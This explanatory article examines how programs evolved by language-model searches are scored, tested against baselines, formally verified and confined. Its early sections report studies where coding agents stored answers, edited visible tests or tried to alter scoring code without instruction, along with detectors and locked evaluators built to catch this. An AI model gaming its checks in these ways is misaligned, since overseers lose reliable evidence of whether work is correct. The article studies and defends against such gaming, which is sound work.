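Ordinary code then combines the results into the single number that AlphaEvolve is designed to increase. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises customers not to use a language model for this calculation. It also recommends partial credit, so that a candidate that passes four of five tests scores 0.8. Without partial credit, the search could not distinguish a nearly correct program from one that fails every test.

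With partial credit, a program can gain more points from speed than it loses by failing a test. Suppose each 1% of extra speed earns one point and each failed test loses 10. A candidate that skips a safety check fails one test but runs 15% faster, so it gains 5 points overall. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns about this and recommends a much larger penalty. The architecture page describes a stricter design, in which only correct programs reach the performance gate. Owners who use penalties during the search can get similar protection by refusing to deploy any winner that breaks a hard constraint.

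The guidance also advises customers to scan for forbidden operations, confirm that nothing outside the editable blocks has changed, and run each program twice on the same input to check that the answers match. They should be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, because it has probably stored the answers. They should also keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model cannot read, and test the winning programs on held-out data after the search.

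Hiding the scoring code makes an exploit harder to find, but a search can still discover one from the scores alone. GenProg's mutations were random, and they still produced the empty list. Google also recommends fixed random seeds, so that the same program always gets the same score. This makes an evaluation easier to reproduce, but in a training search it can also hide luck, because a program that won thanks to one seed will keep its high score until someone changes the seed.

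### How well do detectors work?

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests with language-model judges and with alerts for edits to the test files. Three coding agents attempted 154 programming-contest problems in folders where they could read and change the visible tests. The researchers withheld up to ten test cases per problem and reviewed suspicious solutions themselves.

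Held-out tests flagged some honest attempts and missed some shortcuts. Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of them were reward hacking, such as stored answers, three relied on shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more shortcut solutions passed all the held-out tests, because those tests were drawn at random from the same weak suite as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

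The judges did better. On problems with a clear specification, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cases. On the few problems whose tests did not match their instructions, it raised two false alarms and missed two cases. But the comparison included only 12 known cases of reward hacking among 308 submissions. GPT-5 may also have missed more, because the researchers did not check most of the solutions that no detector had flagged. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues expect larger codebases to be harder to judge.

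Judging kernels was harder for the models that Lange and colleagues used. They tuned three judges to spot compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numerical results, and tested each on 30 kernels. The judges were 82%, 80% and 73% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. Current models would probably do better. Lange and colleagues used the judges only to choose which kernels to test on real hardware, which is sensible because that test catches many of the bad kernels that a judge lets through.

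Another approach is to prevent agents from changing the evaluator. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks and let them edit any file in the workspace, including the code that calculated the score. The agents tried to change the scoring in half of the runs, although nobody had told them to. When the researchers calculated the score with a protected copy of the code instead, none of the attempts succeeded. Using the protected copy lengthened the typical run by 25 to 31%.

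The agents used two small, older language models, so the 50% is weak evidence about current systems. The experiment does show that locking the evaluator is not enough. In separate runs, scripted attacks on a locked evaluator still succeeded every time by reading the held-out answers during training. Stopping both attacks required locking the scoring code and blocking access to the answers. Even that would not have stopped GenProg's empty list, because the sorting test worked exactly as written.

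*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) describes a system that protects live programming contests from cheating. In these contests, people and coding agents compete to write fast kernels. The system combines fixed rules, checks against hardware limits and a language-model judge. When the judge flags a new trick with high confidence, the system turns the finding into a rule that people can inspect and that takes little compute to run. The share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (of 141,800) to 0.37% (of 40,998).

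That is a large drop, but a count of hacks can include only recognized ones, and participants may have behaved differently in the two periods compared. KernelBench's maintainers report that new exploits appear after they fix the known ones, and are often harder to detect. They strongly recommend that people inspect any high-scoring program, even if it has passed all the automated checks. For an auditor with little time, the top of the ranking is a good place to start, because a working exploit will usually end up there.

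### Could good enough tests replace understanding?

A team that wants to deploy an evolved program could reasonably argue that nobody needs to understand it. Tests measure what the program does, which is what users depend on. Engineers already rely on compiled code they never read. Reading code is also unreliable, as the GenProg patches and Lion's hidden limit showed. A test suite can check a million cases overnight and be rerun after every change.

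Statistics partly support this argument. If a program passes all n tests drawn at random from its real workload, and the search used none of them, its owners can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/n of such inputs. After 3,000 passes, the limit is 0.1%. That may be good enough for a tool that suggests search terms, but a scheduling rule that makes a million decisions a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the workload will not change and that the tests can detect wrong answers.

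The main objection is that tests cover only what someone thought to measure. Zhao and colleagues found an example in Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. It passes a widely used suite of more than 900 test programs. In SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled more than 97% of the valid programs that combined several features. Most of its failures were on invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. Its developers had used a suite that checked only valid programs, so running more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the fault.

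Developers can add missing tests once someone knows what is missing, but a richer set of visible tests does not always narrow the gap between visible and hidden scores. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents such a set, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. A test also stops being independent evidence as soon as it guides the search, so the owners need new hidden tests to replace it.

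The disagreement is therefore about how to tell whether the tests were good enough. The score can't settle this, because a program can get a perfect score whether the test suite is complete or has a large gap. Knowing the task, knowing how similar programs have failed, and reading the code all help. For example, reading the formula for Google's scheduling rule shows that it needs a test with a job that requests no memory, which a replay of past workloads would include only by chance.

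Reading for this purpose takes much less work than fully explaining why a program performs well. The fake C compiler contained a table of stored answers and no code for analysing a program, which a reviewer could have seen in a minute without knowing much about compilers. A reviewer can also look for inputs that trigger special treatment, or for constants that match the test data. How much more the owners need to understand depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone would notice it. If an evolved kernel sometimes runs slowly, engineers will see it through monitoring and can restore the old version. But if it sometimes returns slightly wrong numbers, a company could use it for months before anyone found out.

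## What does testing against the replaced program reveal?

Testing an evolved program against the one it replaces can show where the new program is worse, even when nobody knows the right answer, as is usual with schedulers. In this method, called differential testing, an engineer runs both programs on the same jobs and compares the results. A June 2026 study used it on 30 evolved programs and found 49 weaknesses that the evaluators had missed.

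### The old program as a standard

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of telling whether a program behaves correctly on a given input. An oracle is whatever makes that judgement. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) avoided the need to know the right answer by feeding randomly generated programs to several C compilers. If one compiler's result differed from the others, that compiler might have a bug, and only then did a person have to investigate. Some differences were harmless because the C standard leaves certain choices to the compiler.

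The method is now routine at large companies. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han, 2019) surveyed 117 engineers at Google, where hundreds of teams ran modified systems alongside trusted versions. The engineers used the method to supplement ordinary tests and complained that it was slow and gave noisy results.

Differential testing is simplest when a change should leave the output unchanged. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six language models to speed up or simplify Python programs, and ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites gave a different output at least once, and the programs' existing tests missed about a fifth of these rewrites. The newest models in the study included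 GPT-4o and Olmo-3, so current models would probably make fewer such errors.

An evolved scheduling rule is supposed to behave differently from the rule it replaces, so the tester has to look for inputs on which the new rule does worse.

### How AIChilles works

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChilles*, built a tool that searches for such inputs. It looks for four types of weakness.

| Type | What the evolved program does on an input that the baseline handles |
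|---|---|
| Correctness | Crashes or returns an invalid result |
| Running time | Takes longer than the baseline by more than a factor the user sets |
| Memory | Uses more memory at its peak than the baseline, again by more than a set factor |
| Solution quality | Gets a lower score than the baseline |

AIChilles first works out which inputs are valid. The rules are often scattered through the evaluator's code, and a language model asked to list one application's input settings on its own gave very different lists on separate attempts. AIChilles therefore uses an ordinary parser to collect the evaluator's constants and default values. A language model then infers the permitted ranges and the links between settings, such as the rule that no AI model may be larger than a single chip's memory. AIChilles checks these rules by running sample inputs on the baseline, and revises them if the baseline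 fails.

AIChilles then uses a separate language-model agent to search for each type of weakness, because a single agent tended to find one crash and keep proposing variations of it. The agents alter earlier inputs to try to make the evolved program do worse. AIChilles judges the results itself by running that program and the one it replaced, then comparing the measurements.

AIChilles counts how often each line of the evolved program runs, to avoid finding the same fault repeatedly. It skips an input if the search has already explored the pattern of counts it produces, because two inputs can look very different and still make the program do the same work. The counts matter because a slow run often executes the same lines as a fast one, but many more times.

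Finally, AIChilles groups the failing inputs by the function that dominated each run and counts each group as one weakness. This count is rough, since two unrelated crashes in the same function would count as one weakness.

### Forty-nine weaknesses

Zhou and colleagues tested programs evolved for five applications with three frameworks (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram) and two language models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6). They chose the program with the highest evaluator score from each of the 30 combinations. They found 49 weaknesses, of which 25 were in running time, 11 in memory, 7 in correctness and 6 in solution quality.

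Many of the time and memory weaknesses were in programs that choose the order of database transactions. The human-written program builds one order, step by step. One evolved version runs several searches over partly built orders and stores every one it examines. It also limits failed attempts, but the count restarts after each improvement, so the search can continue long after total failures pass the limit.

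Four simpler methods, including random inputs and a single language-model agent, had the same six hours as AIChilles but found fewer weaknesses of every type and none in solution quality. On one application, AIChilles used about $9 worth of language-model calls and 2.4 hours of processor time, which is little compared with the cost of a failure in production.

The total does not show how often users would run into these weaknesses. McKeeman's colleagues used to dismiss bug reports from randomly generated tests with "Nobody would do that", and McKeeman conceded that the complaint had some basis. AIChilles tries to ensure that an input is valid but does not estimate how likely it is to occur in practice.

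### A placement rule that grew tenfold

One of the five applications, Prism, decides which GPU (the type of chip that runs AI models) should hold each of many language models. The 45-line human-written rule sorts the models by how much pressure they put on memory, then places each one on the GPU under the least pressure.

Engram's version, written with Claude Opus 4.6, has 456 lines and scores higher on the benchmark. It builds many placements, then tries to improve each one by moving or swapping models between pairs of GPUs, for up to 25 rounds. Going from 8 GPUs to 64 increases the number of pairs it has to examine from 28 to 2,016, a factor of 72, while the baseline's work per model grows only eightfold.

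OpenEvolve's version is only 66 lines long but has a similar problem. Every time it considers a GPU, it scans all the others. To place 100 models on 64 GPUs, the baseline makes about 6,400 checks and this version makes about 400,000.

The evaluator scored only the quality of the placement and whether the program succeeded, so it did not penalize slow programs. In production, the system may have to recalculate placements whenever demand shifts, and a slow program would leave it running with an outdated placement.

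Zhou and colleagues noticed these problems by reading the code, before they built AIChilles. They also argued that Engram's rule can settle on a poor placement because it accepts only changes that help immediately. But AIChilles found no solution-quality weaknesses in any Engram program. It may have missed this fault, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that a program is safe.

### Eight choices for 20 slots

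Some language models contain many specialized sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Popular experts get overloaded, so the serving system runs extra copies of them, called replicas. The human-written balancing rule adds one replica at a time, always to the expert that currently has the highest load per replica.

AdaEvolve's version, also written with Claude Opus 4.6, saves time by adding replicas in batches of up to 20. It calculates the loads once, lists the busiest experts and gives each expert on the list one replica. The code limits the length of the list to the number of experts but doesn't apply the same limit to the loop that adds the replicas. With 8 experts and 288 replicas, the list has only 8 entries while the loop tries to fill 20 slots, so the program crashes when it tries to read a ninth entry.

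Even with the crash fixed, the batched version can balance load less evenly than the baseline. In a made-up example, three experts have loads of 100, 30 and 20, with one replica each, and the system can add three more replicas. The baseline gives all three to the first expert, because its load per replica is still the highest after the first addition (50) and the second (33). The first expert's replicas then handle 25 each, and the busiest replica in the system is the second expert's, which handles 30. The batched version gives each expert one extra replica, so the first expert's two replicas handle 50 each.

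This version returns a valid answer and raises no error, so only comparing the quality of its answers would reveal the problem. AIChilles found that the evolved rule fell further behind the baseline as the number of experts grew. The crash is easier to notice but may be rarer in practice, since it requires far more replicas than experts.

### Can the search avoid these weaknesses?

Zhou and colleagues tried two remedies, using AdaEvolve and Claude Opus 4.6. The first added a warning about the four types of weakness to the language model's prompt. The second ran AIChilles on every candidate for 100 rounds. If AIChilles found a weakness, the candidate received a penalty of −100, and the language model was given the input that had exposed the weakness.

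| Application | Human-written score | Evolved | Evolved with warnings | Evolved with AIChilles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | 2,832 |
| Model placement | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | 21.89 |
| Expert balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.153 |
| Ordering data to reuse cached prompts | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

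All five programs evolved with the warnings still had at least one type of weakness. The expert-balancing program originally had weaknesses in correctness, memory and solution quality. The version evolved with the warnings had a weakness in running time instead.

Specific examples of failure seem to help more than general warnings. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) describes a system that shows a language model the inputs on which its heuristic did badly and explains why. The resulting heuristics had about 28 times better worst-case performance than FunSearch's, though the system also designed separate heuristics for different kinds of input.

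With AIChilles in the loop, the final programs had no weaknesses it could find, but most of the gains shrank. The gain in transaction scheduling fell from 49% to 3.9%, and the 19% gain in model placement disappeared. Some of the original gains may therefore have depended on behaviour that AIChilles penalized, such as searching for much longer.

Another likely reason is the very strict standard. A candidate fails if it scores lower than the baseline on any valid input the search finds, even if it does better on nearly all others. Few heuristics beat another on every input, and some owners would accept a small loss on rare inputs in return for a 19% gain.

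The score for expert balancing instead rose from 0.141 to 0.153. The feedback may have steered the search away from a poor shortcut, but the table gives only one score for each method, so luck could also explain the rise. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on several of the same applications. Their ranking of the methods often depended on how many of the runs the researchers counted.

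### Testing with inputs the search has not seen

Like any test that guides a search, AIChilles provides weaker evidence about programs it helped select. It is harder to overfit than a fixed set of test cases because it keeps generating new inputs, but it may still miss some faults.

Oj, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *Generative Adversarial Loops* that a method can still fail badly after one round of repair. They tested methods that shrink a language model's working memory, using the same model with its full memory as the baseline. An automated search found a set of inputs on which one method scored 0.25, and a second search then repaired the method, raising its score on that set to 0.85. When the first search looked for new failures, it found inputs on which the repaired method again scored 0.25. The original method scored 0.45 on these inputs, although the search had chosen them to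 defeat the repaired one. Average performance on a standard benchmark rose slightly after the repair, from 0.750 to 0.768, so this benchmark did not reveal the remaining problem.

A stronger approach is to freeze the program and compare it with the baseline on fresh inputs. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues do this with a system called TAILOR in *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026). In one task, requests of different values arrive at a GPU that can accept only a limited number, and the baseline accepts them in order of arrival. When the search optimized for the average result, it produced rules that turned down low-value requests to save room for higher-value ones. These rules were about 30% better than the baseline on average. But when few requests arrived, the higher-value ones never came and capacity went unused, so the rules did worse than the baseline on 7.5% of held-out request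 streams.

Adding deliberately difficult inputs to the search did not solve this. Two versions still did worse than the baseline on 7.4% and 10.4% of streams, because the score was still an average, so large gains elsewhere could outweigh the losses.

TAILOR changes the score instead. For each input, it measures how much worse the candidate did than the baseline, counting improvements as negative. It then averages the worst 5% of these differences. If the five worst results out of 100 are +2, +1, −3, −5 and −10, the average is −3, and the candidate passes despite doing slightly worse on two inputs. If the worst 5% are improvements on average, the overall average is an improvement too. In the GPU task, this score reduced the average gain to about 12%, but the rules did worse than the baseline on fewer than 0.01% of streams.

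After the search, Karimi and colleagues ran each final program on about 28,000 new inputs. Across seven problems, 24 of 35 programs qualified as better than the baseline with 99% confidence, both overall and in the worst 5% of cases. On one problem, none of the five programs qualified, although they were better on average. The guarantee applies only to the baseline and the mix of inputs used in the test, so owners would have to repeat the test if their workload changed.

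### What the comparison cannot reveal

Differential testing needs a meaningful baseline. Beating a starting program that only returns a constant, for example, proves very little. If a program is already in production, that program is the better baseline, even if the search started from something simpler.

Repeated replacement can also weaken the standard. If a test allows each new version to take up to 1.5 times as long as the last, then after three replacements the program could take more than three times as long as the original without ever failing. Keeping the original as a second baseline would prevent this.

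Comparing a new program with the one it replaces does not reveal mistakes that both make. AIChilles also treats an input as invalid if the old program crashes on it, so it cannot detect that both programs fail there. This is sensible when the aim is to find new faults, but an auditor who wants to know whether the new program is safe also needs other tests.

Even a baseline written separately from the new program may share its faults. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs that different people write from one specification fail independently. Course notes from the University of Washington summarize the answer as "probably not", because similar errors often appeared in separate versions. An evolved program is even less independent, because it usually descends from the baseline.

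A flawed measure of quality can also make a bad program look better than the baseline. Oved and colleagues found that the evaluator for transaction scheduling never checks whether a schedule includes every transaction. One evolved program ran only one of the 100 transactions in each workload and scored 21,277, while the best complete schedule scored 4,386. The scores in Zhou and colleagues' repair experiment are all below 4,386, so they don't suggest that those programs skipped transactions.

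Small slowdowns are hard to detect because running times vary. *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* (2026) reports that repeated measurements on cloud machines can differ by more than 100%, but that testers can detect slowdowns of 10% or less by running both versions on the same machines in random order. AIChilles avoids some false alarms by ignoring any slowdown below a minimum factor, so it also misses real slowdowns below that factor.

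*VoxLogicA2* (2026) warns that using language models to test code that language models wrote can become circular, and its developers compared their AI-written engine with a hand-written version and an older tool. AIChilles uses measurements to determine whether a weakness exists, which limits this risk, but a language model still chooses which inputs to try and writes the explanation of each weakness. Zhou and colleagues say these explanations are not always consistent and may describe a nearby symptom instead of the cause. An engineer should therefore trust the failing input more than the explanation, and rerun that input after any repair.

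### Evolving in smaller steps

Zhou and colleagues suggest limiting each round of the search to a small change, such as one condition or one helper function, and testing it against the baseline before accepting it. A reviewer could then see which change caused a problem and undo it. They acknowledge that this might slow improvement.

They describe their repair experiment as initial evidence for this approach. The experiment tested every candidate but did not limit the size of the changes, so it supports frequent testing more than small steps. They also observe that Engram's transaction schedulers stay closer to the human-written program than AdaEvolve's do, and that Engram's programs have fewer types of weakness. However, Engram also produced the 456-line placement rule, so the link between small changes and safety is uncertain.

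Testing one small edit at a time could also block some useful changes. To add replicas in batches, the expert-balancing rule needs both a list of several experts and a loop that works through it. Either edit alone could break the program, and the tester would then reject it before the search could try the other. Owners could allow linked edits in a single patch, as engineers do in ordinary software, but someone would have to decide how large a patch can be before it is too hard to review.

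## When can an evolved program be proved correct or kept within safe limits?

Engineers can prove an evolved program correct when someone can state exactly what it should do and it is simple enough for a prover to analyse. A proof covers every input, including those testers would miss. Few evolved programs meet both conditions, but engineers can often limit the harm from the rest by restricting which decisions they make.

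### Starting from a specification

A formal specification states what a program must do, precisely enough for a computer to check. A specification for sorting a list requires the output to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. The empty list that GenProg returned meets the first requirement but not the second, which the tests had left out.

Some systems derive a program from its specification. *Proof-Based Synthesis of Sorting Algorithms Using Multisets in Theorema* (2019) starts with the statement that every list has a sorted version with the same elements, and has a computer prove it. If the list is empty, the sorted version is the empty list. Otherwise, the proof sets aside the first element, assumes that the rest can be sorted, and inserts the first element where it belongs. These steps describe how to sort a list, so the system can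 extract an algorithm from the proof. The algorithm is correct by construction but may be slow, because the specification sets no requirement for speed.

### Proving that two programs are equivalent

When a correct but slow program already exists, it can serve as the specification for a faster one. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, did this with STOKE, which makes random changes to short sequences of machine instructions and tends to keep those that improve a score. STOKE checks candidates in three steps:

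1. It runs the candidate on 32 test inputs and counts how many bits of the output differ from the original program's.
2. If none differ, it translates both programs into logical formulas and has an automatic solver look for any starting state that would make their results differ.
3. If the solver finds one, STOKE adds it to the tests. If the solver proves that none exists, the programs are equivalent.

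The tests come first because they are so much faster. STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests per second but fewer than 100 proofs.

STOKE's best-known result is a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The new version had 11 instructions and ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of a standard compiler with all optimizations on, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. It used a single instruction where the compiler's code did four multiplications and combined the results.

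STOKE's proofs work only for code without loops, and its searches used integer and fixed-point instructions. To keep the solver fast, Schkufza and colleagues had it treat 64-bit multiplication as an unknown operation that always gives the same output for the same inputs. Two programs proved equivalent this way are also equivalent under real multiplication. But the solver cannot prove that x × 2 equals x + x, so it may reject correct programs. Proving that one multiplication can replace four also requires facts about multiplication, so an auditor of the OpenSSL routine should ask which facts the proof assumed.

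### How AlphaDev's sorting routines reached a standard library

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev used reinforcement learning, not evolution, but its results had to pass similar checks. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how it built routines, one machine instruction at a time, to sort three, four or five numbers. These routines only compare and move numbers, so whether they sort correctly depends only on the relative order of the inputs. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, and five have 541. AlphaDev could test every order, which is as good as a proof for such small routines.

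AlphaDev could not exhaustively test VarInt, a routine that decodes integers in a Google data format, so it used 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. AlphaDev's version was about three times as fast as the human one, but the tests were much weaker evidence of correctness than those for sorting.

Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a brute-force proof that no routine for sorting three numbers is shorter than AlphaDev's, which has 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presented one with 14 instructions and a branchless one with 15. AlphaDev's routine still sorts correctly, but the proof evidently did not cover all programs. Their search was limited to a subset of the processor's instructions and used shortcuts to skip candidates, and either could explain the error.

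A separate checker can make such claims more reliable. An earlier computer search, which used more than a decade of processor time and left 27 gigabytes of records, had found that sorting nine inputs takes at least 25 comparisons. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp confirmed the result from those records, using a checker they had proved correct (*Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof*, 2015). Even if the search program had a bug, the checker would not have accepted a false result. The results of evolved code can be checked in the same way.

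The AlphaDev team translated its sorting routines from machine instructions into C++, and maintainers of the LLVM compiler project reviewed the translation before it entered LLVM's standard C++ library. Gelmi (2022) submitted the translation on January 24, 2022, in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, and disclosed that reinforcement learning had generated the functions.

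Two days later, the reviewer Arthur O'Dwyer suspected that the code made unnecessary copies of the comparator, the function that decides which of two elements comes first. An existing test should have caught this, so O'Dwyer asked the team to find out why it hadn't and to add one that would. In February, O'Dwyer suggested holding the patch back for a while. O'Dwyer was uncomfortable with how much it changed the existing test and wanted other work on sorting to come first.

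Louis Dionne accepted the patch on April 6, after the team limited the new code to a few comparators known to benefit. The patch also added tests that the output was in order and had the same elements as the input, the two parts of the specification for sorting. It entered the library on April 8, 74 days after submission. The reviewers' comments were mostly about how the code fitted into the library, which a proof that it sorts three numbers would not have covered.

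### Evolving programs together with their proofs

Some newer systems use a prover as the evaluator. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) evolves small C programs from descriptions in ordinary language. The language model writes both the program and its formal specification. A candidate scores one point if the specification is well formed and a second if the prover shows that the program meets it. The search stops when a candidate scores both points.

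One of the tasks is to find the largest number in an array. The specification requires the array to have at least one element. The result must be at least as large as every element and equal to one of them, and the program must not change anything in memory that its caller can see. The model must also supply loop invariants, which are conditions that hold on every pass through the loop. Here, the running maximum must be at least as large as every element read so far and equal to one of them. Once the program has read the whole array, these conditions imply that the running maximum is the largest element.

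With the best setup, 90.36% of attempts on a set of 56 tasks passed the prover, compared with 85.36% for the best alternative. On 12 tasks whose descriptions gave only the program's purpose, 88.33% of attempts passed. Without evolution, the same language model reached 65% by repairing a single program using the prover's feedback.

These rates count programs that meet their own specifications, which may not match what the user wanted. If the model had left out the condition that the result must equal one of the array's elements, a program that always returned the largest integer the computer can store would earn both points. Someone has to read the specification to catch this, though it is only a few lines long for a task like this one.

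Samplawski and Cobb (2026), in *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation*, avoided this problem by writing the specification themselves. Their system evolves code that converts readings from a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, into a standard medical format. In ten runs, an average of 37.4% of the programs passed the prover. The first success cost an average of $0.18 and took about ten minutes. All ten runs produced essentially the same program.

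The theorem guarantees that every output follows the rules of the medical format. Those rules require the oxygen value to be a number, but not necessarily the number the device measured, so a program that reported 98% for every patient could pass. The device's own format also allows a reading of 127, presumably as a code for missing data, and a proved program could report this as 127% oxygen. The proof does not show that the evolved programs handle this value sensibly, though they may well do so.

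### Cheaper proofs and the problem of stating them

Writing computer-checked proofs now takes much less time. In August 2026, Claude agents took about 11 days to write the first such proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Lean is a language for writing these proofs. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform for the project, reports that the proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* notes that a mathematician had a five-year grant to do the same work.

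Lean checks every step of the 13-million-line proof, which is too long for anyone to check by hand. But it cannot check whether the theorem is the one people meant. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the version in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean. This was straightforward because the theorem takes one line to state and mathematicians agree on what it means.

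Agents that can write such a proof could probably also prove many facts about evolved programs that would once have taken experts months to prove. Deciding what to prove will usually be harder, and the difficulty varies greatly between the four kinds of evolved code.

### What to prove about each kind of code

The existing version of a kernel can serve as the specification for a new one. But most AI kernels use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each operation, so the new kernel's output doesn't have to match the old one's exactly. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A faster kernel that adds numbers in a different order may be more accurate than the original and still fail a test for exact equality.

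A better approach is to prove that both kernels would give the same result with exact arithmetic, then set a limit on the rounding error. Engineers have to choose that limit carefully, because if they allow errors of 1%, a kernel could skip a step that changes the result by 0.5% and still pass a test of its outputs. Digital circuits such as the one AlphaEvolve simplified are easier to verify, because the new circuit has to match the old one bit for bit.

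Engineers can often prove invariants for schedulers, such as never exceeding a machine's memory. A scheduler that never starts any jobs also satisfies that invariant, so the specification must also require progress. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, show how easy it is to overlook the progress requirement. They used a language model to write 174 controllers for a simulated steel mill, which rolls a slab repeatedly until it is thin enough. An automatic prover showed that none of them would ever roll the steel too thin, exceed the permitted reduction or request a negative reduction.

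The highest-scoring controller still failed to finish 5 of 42 new jobs. In one, it had rolled a slab down to 5.400015 mm and needed to reach 2 mm. The largest reduction allowed was 3.4 mm, which was 0.000015 mm too small to finish in one pass. The controller then requested a reduction of about 0.5 mm, but the simulated mill ignores anything under 1 mm. The thickness did not change, so the controller repeated the request until it ran out of passes. Siboni and colleagues point out that a one-line specification would have caught this: if at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm reduction, the controller must request at least 1 mm.

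Because of a fault, their auditing tool kept outdated values for code that it could not translate for the prover, and so "proved" for 63 controllers that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. After the repair, it could not prove this for any of the 174 controllers, and tests found 13 that broke the rule. An auditor therefore also needs to test the translation, for example on programs with known faults.

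A schedule can be bad even if it meets a specification that requires progress. The best choice often depends on jobs that have not arrived yet, and finding the best schedule can take too long even when all the jobs are known.

For training algorithms, researchers can prove facts about the update rule, such as Lion's limit on the size of each weight. But developers want the trained model to be accurate and behave well, and nobody can yet write that as a specification that a prover could check. Research code has a similar problem unless its result is exact, like AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices. For example, if a program fits an equation to data, a proof about the program cannot establish that the equation describes how the world works.

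### Confining the evolved code

Without a full specification, engineers can still restrict evolved code to choices that are all acceptable. For example, a compiler can "inline" a function by replacing a call to it with a copy of its code, which may change the program's size and speed but should not change its results. Suppose an evolved rule only decides whether to inline each call, while fixed code rules out illegal cases and carries out the inlining correctly. A bad decision can then make the program larger or slower, but not incorrect.

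Hongzheng Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, used AlphaEvolve to write such rules for LLVM. They state that the compiler checks whether inlining is legal before it calls the evolved rule, so its output is "always correct". They print two of the rules, one for making programs smaller and one for making them faster. Only the listing for speed clearly supports the claim, because fixed code there first rejects recursive calls and functions that the compiler cannot inline. In the listing for size, evolved code replaces the function where the speed listing has those checks. Another part of the compiler may do the checking, but readers cannot confirm this from the printed code.

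The guarantee also depends on the evolved code doing nothing except returning an answer. Both rules run inside the compiler and have direct access to the program it is compiling, so a candidate could change that program, crash the compiler or loop forever. The printed rules only read the program, and they are short enough for a reviewer to confirm this. Hongzheng Chen and colleagues also tried giving the evolved rule 38 ready-made measurements instead of full access to the program. This version made a Google search application 4.27% smaller than LLVM's standard rule did, compared with 5.23% for the version with full access. An owner might accept the smaller reduction in return for code that is easier to confine.

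An arithmetic flaw in the printed size rule shows why confinement is useful. The rule inlines a function if its weighted instruction count is below a threshold, which normally starts at 25. The threshold drops by 20 if engineers have marked the function to be kept small, and by 5 if the function has many separate blocks of code. A safeguard is meant to keep the threshold from falling below zero, but the code uses a type of number that can't be negative. Subtracting 1 from 0 therefore gives 4,294,967,295, which passes the safeguard as a valid positive number.

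With the printed values, the two penalties bring the threshold to exactly 0, so the flaw has no effect on functions with no arguments. But according to a comment in the code, engineers can tune these values. If someone raised the first penalty from 20 to 21, the compiler would start copying some of these functions into every place that calls them, regardless of their size. Programs would grow, possibly by a lot, but should still produce correct results.

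The speed rule contains an intron, which is code that has no effect. It penalizes recursive calls, but the fixed code has already rejected them. An automatic tuner still set the penalty to 22, and an engineer might waste time trying to work out why.

Magellan's performance claims are strongest for program size. Its rule shrank more than ten Google programs by an average of 8.79%, slightly more than the 8.52% from the neural network Google was already using. The rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, but Hongzheng Chen and colleagues caution that a rule with as many goals as LLVM's might not be as short.

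The speed result is more modest. Two searches from scratch failed to beat LLVM's rule. A third, which started from the first search's best result, beat LLVM's rule by 0.61% on one large program. On another compiler task, register allocation, the evolved rule was still 0.15% behind the human-written one, although the paper describes the two as matching.

This kind of confinement does not suit every choice. Magellan also evolved rules for dividing an AI model's work among several chips, where total memory use must stay under a limit. A poor division could exceed the limit and make the job fail, so fixed code would have to check memory use before using the result.

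### Fallbacks and time limits

Ordinary code can also protect a system while an evolved program runs. It can set a time limit for the program, check the result against the hard constraints, and use the old program if the result is late or invalid. This would have contained the crash in AdaEvolve's expert-balancing rule. It would also have prevented a slow placement rule from delaying the system, as long as the old rule still had time to run.

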